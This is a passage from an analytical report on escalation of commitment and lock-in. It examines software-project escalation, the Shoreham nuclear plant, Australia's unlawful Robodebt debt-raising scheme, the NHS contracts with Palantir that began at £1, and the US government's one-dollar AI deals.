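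Escalation lasted 21 months on average, and half the cases lasted 15 months or more. To find out what predicted it, Keil and colleagues sent some auditors a different version of the survey, which asked about a completed project that had gone smoothly. They compared what auditors reported about the main decision-maker in each kind of project. The table gives odds ratios. If the odds of escalation are 1 to 4 without some feature (a 20% probability), an odds ratio of 21 makes them 21 to 4 (84%).

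| What the auditor reported about the decision-maker | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Argued that the project had come too far or was nearly finished | 21.3 |
| Hid, distorted or put a positive spin on bad news | 7.3 |
| Gave past investment as a reason to continue | 4.2 |
| Put self-interest first, or worked where bad news harmed careers | 3.7 |
| Would have looked bad if the project stopped, or was closely identified with it | 3.6 |
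| Had started or was deeply involved in the project, and kept voicing support | 1.2 (not significant) |

Nearness to completion appears to matter far more than any other factor. Software projects are especially prone to this effect because programmers' estimates of progress tend to climb steadily to 90% and then stay there. Keil and colleagues cite projects that were reportedly 90% complete for half their duration.

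But the comparison exaggerates the effect. Nobody needs to argue that a project has come too far to quit unless somebody has suggested quitting, and the auditors chose comparison projects that they had never wanted to stop. Such arguments may therefore be more a sign of trouble than a cause of escalation. The survey should have compared the escalated projects with troubled projects that managers did stop, but it included none. The same flaw affects the outcomes. Auditors rated 23% of escalated projects as completed and successful, compared with 84% of the others, but a project that ran smoothly to completion was always likely to count as a success.

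The last row of the table is weak evidence about self-justification because auditors could not see what decision-makers felt, and because the manager of a thriving project is also likely to be involved and supportive. Keil and colleagues warn against reading the result as a refutation of self-justification.

Experiments can separate these influences better. Wang and Keil (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation*, combined 20 laboratory experiments and found a large sunk-cost effect, which was stronger when the imaginary project involved information technology. The results varied more than chance could explain, so the average hides real differences between experiments. The effect also may not carry over to real spending, since Negrini and colleagues found the reverse effect with actual investments.

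### Shoreham and the stages of escalation

In 1966 the Long Island Lighting Company announced a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, New York, at an estimated cost of $75 million. By 1989 the cost had risen more than sixty-fold, to over $5 billion, and general inflation explains only about a fourfold rise. The company then agreed with New York State to abandon the plant, which had never begun operation.

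Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, used this history to examine a model in which the reasons for continuing a project change as it ages. At the start, when Shoreham was a $75 million proposal, the reasons lie in the *project* itself, because the expected return looks good and early setbacks look temporary. As bad news accumulates, *psychological* reasons such as self-justification and loss framing take over, along with *social* ones, because managers who have defended the project in public would lose face by stopping. Eventually the reasons are *organisational*. Once a company has put billions of dollars into one plant, whole departments exist to build it and the company's finances may depend on its opening, so even a new chief executive with no pride at stake would find it hard to abandon.

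In the terms used earlier, this model describes a project that begins as a reasonable bet, passes through escalation and ends close to lock-in. Replacing the manager may work as a remedy during escalation, but by the end somebody has to lower the exit cost, which at Shoreham required a negotiated agreement with the state.

Ross and Staw studied one extreme case, so Shoreham can't show how common this sequence is. Nearly three quarters of the software projects in Keil and colleagues' survey escalated for two years or less. The decision to keep building Shoreham may also have a less psychological explanation. A regulated utility may be able to charge its customers for a plant that runs but not for one it abandons, which would give the company a forward-looking reason to finish even a plant that was bad for the public.

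A run of optimistic forecasts can produce a similar disaster even though each decision looks correct. Suppose a finished plant would be worth $2 billion, and at every annual review the engineers say that finishing it will cost another $600 million. If that forecast is right, the company should continue. After five years it has spent $3 billion on a plant that would be worth $2 billion, and the engineers still say they need $600 million. Managers should ignore the money already spent, but by the third review the failed forecasts are good evidence that the engineers' estimates are unreliable. If managers keep accepting those estimates, they are escalating.

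### When continuing is the right decision

Camerer and Weber give an example of how outsiders can misjudge such decisions. A studio budgets $150 million for a film that it expects to earn $200 million. Partway through, it has spent $200 million and needs another $85 million. The film will lose $85 million overall because the original forecast was mistaken, but the studio should still finish it, because spending another $85 million will bring in $200 million of revenue.

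Researchers can make this error too. Meyer (2013), in *The psychology of project termination*, asked 482 people with some project experience whether to continue a project that was over budget. It was planned to cost $25 million and return 30%, bringing in $32.5 million, but its estimated cost had risen to $33.5 million. Different groups saw the project at different points, and overall 64% chose to continue. Meyer attributed this largely to optimism, since a simple calculation shows the project will lose money.

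That calculation includes the money already spent. In the latest version, the company had spent $27.5 million, needed another $6 million to finish, and could recover $14 million by stopping. Stopping would leave it with $20 million to use elsewhere, while finishing would bring in $32.5 million, so on the figures given, continuing was clearly right. In the earliest version, the company had spent only $5 million, and finishing meant giving up $31 million to get $32.5 million, a return of about 5%. Continuing at that point was a mistake, because almost any other project would have been better.

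Meyer's participants had the figures, but people who study real organisations rarely know what managers expected to gain by continuing, what the alternatives were or how much stopping would have cost. Keil and colleagues used the auditor's opinion instead, yet more than a fifth of the projects that auditors would have stopped or redirected succeeded. Some of these may have recovered because managers eventually redirected them, and others may have been sound all along. Guenzel's method avoids this difficulty, because a chance movement in the stock market is no reason to keep a business. But it measures only an average tendency across hundreds of firms, so it doesn't show which of them should have sold.

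Another legitimate reason to continue a project is to learn from it. Camerer and Weber imagine a restaurant chain that is renovating one dining room at a loss. Finishing may still be worthwhile, because the company can use the result to decide whether to renovate all the others. An office could defend continuing a disappointing AI trial in the same way, provided that it measures the results and has not already decided to extend the trial to every team.

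### How AI deployments compare

Few people can see how well an AI deployment is going, which is also the main weakness of the software projects. The supplier and the manager who chose the system often control the figures. A system that handles nine letters in ten correctly looks nearly finished, but the tenth may take most of the work. Staff may also have to check all ten because they cannot tell which one is wrong.

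Basketball teams have a good measure of performance and a substitute on the bench. An office with an AI assistant may have no such measure or replacement, so the office's mistakes could last longer than two or three seasons. The office can create both at some expense, for instance by giving a random sample of letters to clerks or to a rival product and comparing the results.

Accounting practice also helps banks by making them put a value on doubtful loans, which gives a new manager a regular occasion to admit a predecessor's mistake. An organisation that pays for an AI system by monthly subscription has no asset to write down and can let the subscription continue without review. A new manager may also be less useful there than in a bank, where a successor can judge an old loan from the borrower's accounts. Someone who takes over a department that uses an AI assistant may have no idea how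 the department worked before the assistant arrived.

The comparison with Shoreham is weaker. A nuclear plant produces nothing until it is complete, so abandoning one that is 90% built is painful. An AI system can be useful from the first week, and its owner can usually withdraw it from one task and keep it for another. Camerer and Weber suggest that companies with many small research projects avoid escalation because they judge the projects as a group and expect most to fail. An organisation running twenty separate AI trials could do the same.

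AI also changes faster than nuclear engineering. Rapid progress makes switching to a better product more valuable, but it makes waiting more reasonable too, because the supplier's next model may fix the fault. A manager who predicts such a fix could be making a sound forecast or an excuse. One way to tell is to write down what the next model should achieve and by when, and then see whether the manager accepts the result.

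## Robodebt: an automated debt system built on forecast savings

Writing a forecast down helps little if the people responsible for it feel bound to make it come true. In 2015 the Australian government put the expected savings from a new automated system into its national budget before anyone had tested whether it could produce them. The government used the system, later known as Robodebt, to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. It ran for four years, although government lawyers had doubted its legality before it began.

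Most of what the public knows about Robodebt comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023). Former judge Catherine Holmes led the inquiry, which heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents.

Robodebt was a program that compared two sets of records and applied fixed rules, the most important of which was a division. It used no machine learning, and anyone could check the division by hand, so its mistakes should have been easier to correct than those of a modern AI system. The case is still relevant to AI because the decisions officials made about the program are ones that any office makes when it automates. They forecast how much staff time and money the system would save, removed the people who used to check its results, and left those affected to find the errors. An AI system that estimated people's incomes could fail in the same way, and its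 errors would be harder to trace.

### How averaging created debts

Australian law bases welfare payments on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, had the fortnightly earnings that recipients reported. The tax office had figures from employers, but these often covered a whole year. *Income averaging* means dividing the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights it covers.

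Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the other 13. The person claims benefits during the second half of the year and truthfully reports no income. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the program averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. The person therefore appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights without work.

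The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Under a simplified rule in which a benefit of A$500 falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the program calculates an overpayment of A$450 each fortnight. The person, who owes nothing, receives a demand for A$5,850, which the scheme's 10% penalty raises to A$6,435.

Officials had occasionally used averaging before, usually with the recipient's agreement. It does no harm to someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people on benefits often have irregular earnings. Peter Whiteford, an expert for the inquiry, noted in Austaxpolicy that students are especially likely to be misjudged, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

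Under the old system, staff picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches each year, looked through each file and asked employers for details. Robodebt shifted that work to recipients, who had to explain earnings from up to five years earlier or have a debt raised against them automatically. The department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months.

### Legal advice and the budget, 2014 to 2015

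The idea came from a Human Services branch under pressure to carry out more reviews. In June 2014 its staff wrote that the law already allowed averaging, but they had misread a section that permits it only in particular circumstances. Later that year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law and policy, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be lawful. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes a Social Services official who called the method "flawed" in November.

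Human Services also had evidence that the method was inaccurate. In 2014 it found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That percentage does not measure the size of the errors, but it was reason enough to investigate how large they were.

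In January 2015 Social Services told Human Services that the scheme needed new legislation. Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits for years, and the Royal Commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition. Instead of seeking legislation, Human Services officials removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from the proposal.

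Several people could have stopped the scheme at this point. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed a brief on 20 February that mentioned the need to change the law. The proposal he took to a Cabinet committee a month later stated that no legislation was necessary and that officials would not change how they assessed income. The Royal Commission found that Morrison should have asked what had happened in between. It also concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the top official at Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and kept silent, because the minister wanted the scheme and the promised savings depended on averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, avoided asking how the scheme would work without averaging. The committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

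The May budget included a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The forecast was based on 866,857 mismatches from three tax years, but a mismatch is not necessarily a debt, and staff had already examined the most promising 20,000 or so for each year. The forecast also assumed that recipients would resolve nearly everything online, with little help from staff.

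Once a government has counted a scheme's forecast savings in its budget, the scheme becomes much harder to cancel. If a scheme is expected to save A$100 million but will save only A$10 million, cancelling it costs taxpayers at most A$10 million, but the minister who cancels it must announce a gap of A$100 million and find the money elsewhere. The political part of X, the exit cost, therefore grows as the forecast overstates the savings by more, which makes the scheme harder to abandon.

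The government then widened that gap. In its 2015 mid-year budget update, it extended Robodebt to two more tax years, and in the 2016 update it added another three. It eventually budgeted for a total of A$4.772 billion in savings from 2014–15 to 2021–22.

### The pilot and the national rollout, 2015 to 2016

Human Services ran its main pilot in May and June 2015, after Cabinet had approved the scheme. It contacted 1,000 people and then another 1,600. About 60% did not respond, far more than the budget forecast had assumed. The scheme used averaging to calculate debts for people who did not respond, so the pilot showed that averaging would be the normal method, although officials later called it a "last resort".

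Staff drafted a brief on the results for Campbell. According to a November email, Mark Withnell, the general manager who had helped develop the scheme, had advised that the brief would not go to her. The Royal Commission could not tell whether Campbell had heard the results in person or whether staff were afraid to give her bad news, which would be an example of the mum effect that Keil and colleagues found in software projects. A manual version of the scheme had already begun on 1 July. A pilot run after the savings are in the budget can improve a scheme but is unlikely to stop it.

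Frontline staff also saw the problem. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her supervisors that the process did not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. She had no power to stop the process, and her managers continued it.

In September 2016 Human Services fully launched the online version and began sending 20,000 notices a week, as many cases as staff used to review in a year. Nobody had properly evaluated the pilot, and the department did not plan to test the screens on users until 2017. It deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people online, where the system sometimes deleted income they had already declared or counted the same job twice. The Royal Commission concluded that with so much attention on the promised savings, it was "never an option to stop".

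### Complaints, a tribunal and the Ombudsman, 2017

By 27 January 2017 the online system had led to debts calculated by averaging for 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed. Newspapers carried many reports of people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard about them from debt collectors. A young man's suicide had also been reported. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to the minister in December to explain why averaging gave wrong answers. The Royal Commission considered that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point, but instead chose to "double down".

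Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, could have asked Cabinet to reconsider. He had staff add a manual step before averaging, and the department suspended averaging in some cases until August, but he would not reconsider the method itself. The Royal Commission accepted that Tudge felt bound by Cabinet's decision, but held that a minister in that position could still have raised the problem with a more senior minister. It also found that he wanted to save face after praising the system in public, and that he abused his power by using information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism. By July, Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor, but he ordered no comprehensive review.

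Human Services had never obtained legal advice on averaging as the scheme used it. Its acting secretary requested this advice on 6 January. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had staff drop the request because she feared the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government and had begun to examine Robodebt, would learn that the scheme was unlawful.

Social Services, which did have legal advice, first withheld the 2014 opinion from the Ombudsman and supplied a new one, which approved averaging as a last resort without citing any statute or case. When the Ombudsman's office pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the scheme to address the concerns in it. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system produced accurate debts from the information available, and ministers quoted this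 for the next two years as proof that the scheme was legal. The Ombudsman had relied on the departments' own account, and the resulting report made the scheme harder to stop.

On 8 March 2017, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people can challenge government decisions, ruled that averaging a person's income did not by itself prove a debt. Human Services could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal but did not. It complied with such rulings one person at a time and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its lower-level decisions, so few other recipients could learn that the argument had worked.

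Human Services also hired the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix the scheme. The firm had almost finished a critical report when, according to the Royal Commission, Campbell decided that the department should not receive it.

### How it ended, 2018 to 2019

Renée Leon replaced Campbell at Human Services in September 2017. The field studies of bank loans and takeovers suggest that a successor with no part in the original decision should find it easier to reverse. But a change of leader helps only if somebody gives the new leader the facts. Leon asked whether the department had made an error over one tribunal case, and whether the program was lawful. The chief counsel, Annette Musolino, assured her that it was lawful. The Royal Commission thought that candid advice would have raised the question of why Musolino had not given it in 2017.

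Campbell had moved to the top post at Social Services, the department that should have been checking the scheme. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told the department in a draft opinion that the law did not allow it to decide benefits by averaging. The department paid the bill but never asked for a final version, and the Royal Commission accepted that two senior officials who could have acted on the draft had never heard of it.

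Leon was also partly to blame. In March 2019 she persuaded the Ombudsman to remove a section on legality from a second report, telling him that the legal position was "not uncertain".

Two recipients finally forced a decision by suing in the Federal Court. After the first, Masterton, filed her case in February 2019, the government's lawyers advised that she was likely to win. Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. Its lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, for an opinion, but the department took five months to send the request. On 24 September, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged figures could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income.

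Stuart Robert, by then the responsible minister, did not learn of the opinion until 29 October. On 19 November he announced that the government would no longer raise debts on averaging alone. The government soon settled the second case, Amato's, and accepted a court declaration that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. It closed the scheme on 30 June 2020.

### What it saved and what it cost

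| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Savings forecast in budgets, 2014–15 to 2021–22 | A$4.772 billion |
| Estimated savings delivered | A$406 million |
| Cost of building, running and winding back the scheme | A$971 million |
| Net cost to the government, as of 2023 | A$565 million |
| Refunds to about 381,000 people | A$746 million |
| Debts cancelled in total | A$1.751 billion |
| First class action, settled in 2020 | A$112 million |
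| Second class action, settled in 2025 | Up to A$548.5 million |

For every A$100 of forecast savings, the government received A$8.50 and spent more than A$20 to get it. The lower rows of the table can't be added together to give a total loss, because the cancelled debts appear to include debts people had already repaid. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* gives a total of A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts, raised against about 526,000 people.

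Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* states that 54% of recipients in the first class action settlement got less than A$300 and a quarter got less than A$50. After the Royal Commission reported, the claimants' lawyers appealed that settlement. According to Austaxpolicy's *Government settles robodebt class action appeal*, the second settlement provides A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, all subject to the Federal Court's approval. Late registrations closed on 15 May 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. If the government pays the full settlement, its net cost will roughly double, to about A$1.1 billion.

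### What ministers and officials said in their defence

Before Robodebt, when the department used averaging, it relied on the recipient's agreement or on other evidence. Officials argued that the department had always used averaging, and that under Robodebt it did so only when people had passed up the chance to correct their records. They were partly right, since recipients could send in payslips, but the pilot had shown that most people would not respond at all.

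Morrison told the Royal Commission that officials had described averaging as an established, "foundational" way of working. The Commission rejected this as untrue. After its report, Morrison rejected every adverse finding and expressed regret for the scheme's unintended consequences (The New Daily, *‘Gross betrayal’*, 2023). Campbell called her failure to correct the Cabinet proposal an oversight. Robert said that Cabinet solidarity obliged him to defend the scheme in public. The Commission replied that solidarity did not oblige him to quote statistics he knew could not be right.

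Some other ministers had better excuses. Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services in 2015, was entitled to trust the assurance in the proposal that nothing would change. Officials told Michael Keenan, who held that post in 2018, that the legal basis was "sound", though the Royal Commission still thought he should have checked.

Holmes referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. The Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the 2015 Cabinet submission, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report found no corrupt conduct by Morrison, Campbell, Musolino or Catherine Halbert, another Social Services official. The Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions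 are not admissible in a criminal trial.

These findings do not clear the other four of the earlier criticism, because corrupt conduct is narrower than bad judgement. They are still a reason for caution about motives. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had so little direct evidence of what happened that it relied heavily on emails and briefs, and its account of why Campbell or Musolino kept silent is partly inference.

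### How much of this was escalation?

Robodebt began because of pressure for savings, a misreading of the law and a misleading proposal. Escalation does not explain the decision to start it, because there was no earlier commitment to escalate. If Cabinet had seen the 2014 advice, it would have had to seek legislation that might well have failed. The deception was easy because the budget rules did not require departments to attach legal advice, and Social Services usually shared its advice only when asked.

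The best evidence of escalation comes from early 2017, when the government kept the method even though the bad news was public. The minister had praised the system and wanted to save face. Most of the 526,000 people probably received their debts after that point, even allowing for those who received them under the earlier manual version. The government also made the scheme harsher. In 2018 it extended interest charges on the debts, and Keenan approved a plan to stop some debtors from leaving the country, adding, "We can go harder with this measure." But Keenan had not started the scheme and believed it was lawful, so his decision seems to have come more from bad information than from a need to justify himself.

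Concealment differs from the sincere misreading that Schultze and colleagues measured, because an official who hides a legal opinion has probably understood it well. But both can happen because people who have committed to a scheme have more to lose if it turns out to be flawed.

Lock-in is harder to judge here because ministers and officials were locked in to the scheme, although the country could have left it at any time. The government owed refunds for unlawful debts whether it continued or not, so those refunds belong on both sides of the decision, like K. The savings were also missing either way. Stopping in 2017 would have cost taxpayers little and avoided much of what followed. But ministers and officials would have had to admit to the refunds and the budget gap at once, and both grew with every month of delay.

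The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that budget proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and that departments document the assumptions behind forecast savings and show them to the finance department. It also asked the government to consider a common legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman. In March 2026, the member of parliament Chaney was still calling for the legal framework in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, and argued that progress in AI made it more urgent.

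These changes make an unlawful scheme harder to hide, and an independent reviewer could challenge the figures. But none of the 57 recommendations would stop a government from counting savings before a pilot has measured them. A department could document every assumption behind its savings forecast for an AI system, confirm that the system is legal, and still have the forecast savings in the budget before the pilot ends.

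## Near-free first contracts: the NHS data platform and one-dollar AI for US agencies

How hard a system is to abandon depends more on how people use it than on what they paid for it, and a free system spreads easily. A first contract for £1 or $1 can therefore create lock-in, even though it seems much safer than Robodebt, which was hard to cancel from the start because Australia had written the savings into its budget. The near-free contract seems safer because the official who signs it promises the finance ministry very little and has hardly any spending to defend later.

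The National Health Service (NHS) in England adopted Foundry, a data platform from the American company Palantir, for £1 in March 2020, and in November 2026 the government decided to keep it until 2029. Foundry brings together data from separate systems so that people can analyse it. It is not an AI model, but its contracts show what can follow a near-free start over more than six years, whereas the US government's one-dollar AI deals date only from August 2025.

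### From a £1 data store to a £330 million platform

Early in the pandemic, officials needed to know how many beds, ventilators and staff each hospital had. A government blog post, *The power of data in a pandemic* (2020), announced a data store to provide this information and named Palantir among five technology companies working on it. In the post, the government promised that officials would use the data only for Covid-19. Once the outbreak was contained, it wrote, "we will close the Covid-19 datastore", and the companies would destroy or return the data.

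Palantir had been hoping for a longer relationship with the NHS. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Data giant given 'emergency' Covid contract had been wooing NHS for months* (2021) draws on emails that begin in July 2019, when Palantir's UK head hosted a dinner for the chair of NHS England, which runs the service. In January 2020 the chair watched a demonstration of Palantir's software in San Francisco.

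Dividing the price of each contract by its length gives a rough monthly rate.

| Start | Length | Value | Per month | How NHS England chose the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | About three months | £1 | Almost nothing | Emergency contract |
| Mid-2020 | Four or six months | £1 million to £1.5 million | £0.25 million | Extension |
| December 2020 | Two years | £23.5 million | £1.0 million | Purchase from a list of approved suppliers, with no published tender |
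| December 2022 | Six months | £11.5 million | £1.9 million | Extension, with no other supplier considered |
| June 2023 | One year | £24.9 million | £2.1 million | Purchase under an existing framework, with no open tender |
| November 2023 | Three years, extendable to seven | Up to £330 million | £3.9 million over seven years | Open competition with seven tenders |

The second row gives a range because two accounts differ. Digital Health's *Palantir awarded £23m deal to continue work on NHS Covid-19 Data Store* (2020) reports a four-month extension for £1 million, while the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports six months at the same monthly price. Either way, NHS England had committed about £61 million to Palantir before it awarded the company a contract through open competition.

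The table shows how quickly a temporary tool became a large, permanent purchase. The monthly rates do not show how much Palantir raised its price for the same service, because the later contracts included more. By 2023 NHS England was also using the software to reduce waiting lists, and the last contract can cover up to 240 organisations.

The promise to close the store weakened within nine months. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that the December 2020 contract let the NHS use the software for "general business-as-usual monitoring". The campaign groups openDemocracy and Foxglove sued over that contract. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the government then committed to not extending Palantir's work beyond the pandemic without a consultation, although City AM's *NHS hits back in legal row over £23m data deal with Palantir* describes a dispute over which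 side had backed down.

When the contract ran out in December 2022, NHS England extended it to allow time for a proper tender. NHS England (2023) wrote in its contract notice that replacing Palantir before the tender would mean running two procurements for the same service, which would be "both impractical and uneconomic". The extension cost 49% of the original contract, just under the 50% limit in the notice. The Department of Health and Social Care later confirmed that officials had considered no other supplier.

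This was already an argument from exit cost, and by August 2022, when NHS England awarded the extension, it was probably correct. But NHS England had known the end date since 2020, and a buyer that starts looking for alternatives too late creates part of its own exit cost. The notice mentions "a number of reasons" why NHS England had not held a tender sooner, without naming any.

The next contract paid Palantir £24.9 million for a year of "transition and exit" (NHS England, 2023). The company would keep its pandemic products running and help move them to whichever supplier won the contract for the new Federated Data Platform. A group led by Palantir won that contract five months later.

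### An open competition with an incumbent

The competition looks conventional on paper. NHS England's *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2023) records seven tenders, which assessors scored 60% on quality, 30% on price and 10% on social value. The notice values the first term, to February 2027, at £182.2 million. The NHS pays for what it uses, so neither that figure nor the £330 million forecast is a commitment.

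Palantir's rivals had to bid against a system that was already running. In 2020 Cori Crider, then Foxglove's director, told Digital Health that a new supplier was unlikely because Palantir had built the dashboards the NHS relied on. Digital Health's *Palantir's road to the Federated Data Platform contract* (2023) reports that by late 2022 NHS England officials were strongly encouraging hospital trusts to use Foundry for other pilot projects. In October 2023, a month before NHS England awarded the contract, a senior official asked medical directors at the pilot sites to sign a letter of support for the platform.

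The assessors may still have chosen the best bid, since Palantir had run the service for three years and experience is a legitimate part of quality. But the NHS had paid for that experience through contracts that no other company could bid for. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, early adoptions make a product more valuable to later adopters, and the £1 contract did the same for Palantir.

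### Does the platform work?

A government spokesperson credited the platform in June 2026 with faster cancer diagnoses and thousands of extra patients treated each month, as quoted in Healthcare Management's *MPs urge Government to cancel Palantir's NHS contract*. NHS England's *Contract explainer* says the platform was among only 14% of major government programmes to get a "Green" rating in July 2025. Uptake has run ahead of plan, and in February 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care expected 85% of trusts to have adopted the platform by the end of March.

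The rating and the uptake figures are weak evidence of benefit. Green means that a programme is on track, but a programme can deliver software on time without helping patients. Uptake would be stronger evidence if hospitals had been free to ignore the platform. The government maintained in January 2026 that it had not formally mandated the platform, but the Department of Health and Social Care told Parliament in April that, under the government's planning framework, every trust and local health board is expected to join and start using the core products by 2028/29.

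Results from individual hospitals are more relevant. Digital Health reported that waits for a first appointment for suspected gynaecological cancer fell by an average of two days at Chelsea and Westminster, one of the early pilot sites. But hospitals change many things at once, and early pilot sites tend to be keen, so measuring the software's effect requires comparing hospitals that have it with similar hospitals that don't.

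Parliament's Health and Social Care Committee examined the evidence in 2026 and was not convinced. According to Healthcare Management's *Government urged to drop Palantir's Federated Data Platform*, the committee noted in its letter to the minister that NHS England itself had acknowledged a lack of evidence for the claimed benefits. The committee also argued that other tools could achieve the same or similar results. If so, much of the platform's value might survive a change of supplier.

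NHS England commissioned an independent evaluation only more than two years after Palantir won the platform contract. Digital Health's *Imperial College Projects wins contract to evaluate FDP* (2026) reports that the evaluation contract was awarded on 29 January 2026 for £700,237, about 0.2% of the £330 million forecast. The final report is due in 2029. By then nearly every trust should be using the platform, leaving the evaluators few hospitals not using it for comparison. They may have to rely on differences in when trusts joined.

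### The break clause

The platform's so-called "break clause" was an option not to extend the contract. NHS England had committed to three years, ending in early 2027, and could then add two years and two further periods of one year. Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, explains that NHS England had to tell Palantir by December 2026 if it was not going to extend.

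Pressure to leave grew during the year. In June the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee recommended ending the contract in 2027 and either building a replacement inside the NHS or finding one from a British company, according to *MPs' warning over Palantir's NHS contract welcomed* (2026) by the Doctors' Association UK (DAUK). In September, DAUK (2026) made more practical demands, asking the government to publish its revised business case, show how portable the system was, assess other suppliers and in-house options, and prepare a transition plan. Some opponents objected mainly to Palantir's politics and its work for security agencies, which are reasons to leave even if the software is excellent.

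NHS England argued that it had guarded against lock-in. Its contract explainer lists the short first term, a right to export data at any time, terms for moving services to another supplier, and the NHS staff who build and maintain many of the national products. Patients' main records also remain in other systems, so hospitals would not lose them if the platform disappeared.

These protections lower X, the exit cost, but the explainer does not say by how much. The NHS owns the products it commissioned, while Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry. The NHS would have to rebuild those products if they only work inside Foundry, but if they can run on another platform with modest changes, most of the exit cost is testing and retraining. A demonstration of the kind DAUK requested would have helped show which is the case.

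The NHS also had no clear exit criterion. According to the explainer, a review before any extension will consider uptake, benefits, strategy and the state of the market, but the explainer does not give a level of benefit below which the NHS would leave. In May 2026 an MP asked the Department of Health and Social Care whether it would publish the criteria and performance measures before ministers decided.

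On 16 November, health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would continue until March 2029 while the government ran a new tender. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and wanted the replacement to use open standards and avoid dependence on any single technology. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid. Foxglove responded in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) that ministers could have given Palantir notice but had chosen to continue for two more years.

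The timetable leaves little time to change supplier. The tender will begin in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months, finishing between about January and June 2029. Even if it starts on the first possible day, the NHS will have under three months to move every hospital to the new system before the extension ends. In 2023 it allowed twelve months for a smaller move. If the tender starts in the autumn, there may be no winner in time. The contract still has its two one-year options, and unless the schedule improves, officials could easily end up saying in 2028 that another change of supplier would be impractical. The evaluation may also arrive too late to influence the choice.

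According to EveryDoctor's *Palantir and the NHS*, the government said it extended the contract to maintain continuity of care. This is plausible, since hospitals use the platform to schedule operations and discharge patients. But *One end date is not an exit* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) relays Foxglove's claim that the contract already obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after termination. If this is right, ministers could have declined to extend and still kept the service running until March 2029. The claim is second-hand, and how much it weakens the government's case depends on what the support would cost and include.

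Lock-in is a more likely explanation for the decision than escalation. Ministers planned to look for an alternative but still judged that leaving in 2027 would cost too much. The Labour ministers who took office in 2024 had inherited the contract from a Conservative government and had little reputation invested in it, though some NHS England officials may have had more. But ministers also praised the platform, and without a published estimate of L, S or X, nobody outside government can rule out justified persistence. Every hospital that joins before 2029 and builds its routines around Foundry makes a later exit more expensive.

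### One dollar per agency

In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can use. In August 2025 it began announcing AI deals at nominal prices under a programme called OneGov. OpenAI and Anthropic charged $1 per agency for access to ChatGPT and Claude, and Google charged $0.47 for Gemini. According to the GSA, the Claude deal covered all three branches of government for up to a year and included technical support to help agencies build Claude into their "productivity and mission workflows". Such support makes the product more useful and harder to remove.

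By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI offers, giving about 3.4 million people access, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Far fewer may have been using the tools. OpenAI reported over a million users, but that figure included state and local governments.

FedScoop gave 30 September 2026 as the end date for the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude offers. The GSA announcement had described Google's offer as valid "through 2026", which may have meant the federal fiscal year, since that also ends on 30 September. Weeks before the end date, agencies could find only partial information about the terms that would follow. According to a reseller's page for Gemini, customers would have to renew at a per-user price, but the page did not list the price. The page for ChatGPT mentioned tiers based on the number of users, and the one for Claude gave only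 the date when access would end.

At a conference in August, GSA official Birgit Smeltzer said that some suppliers had agreed to extend their offers and others were preparing new ones. Smeltzer said prices would "eventually increase" (FedScoop, *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*, 2026).

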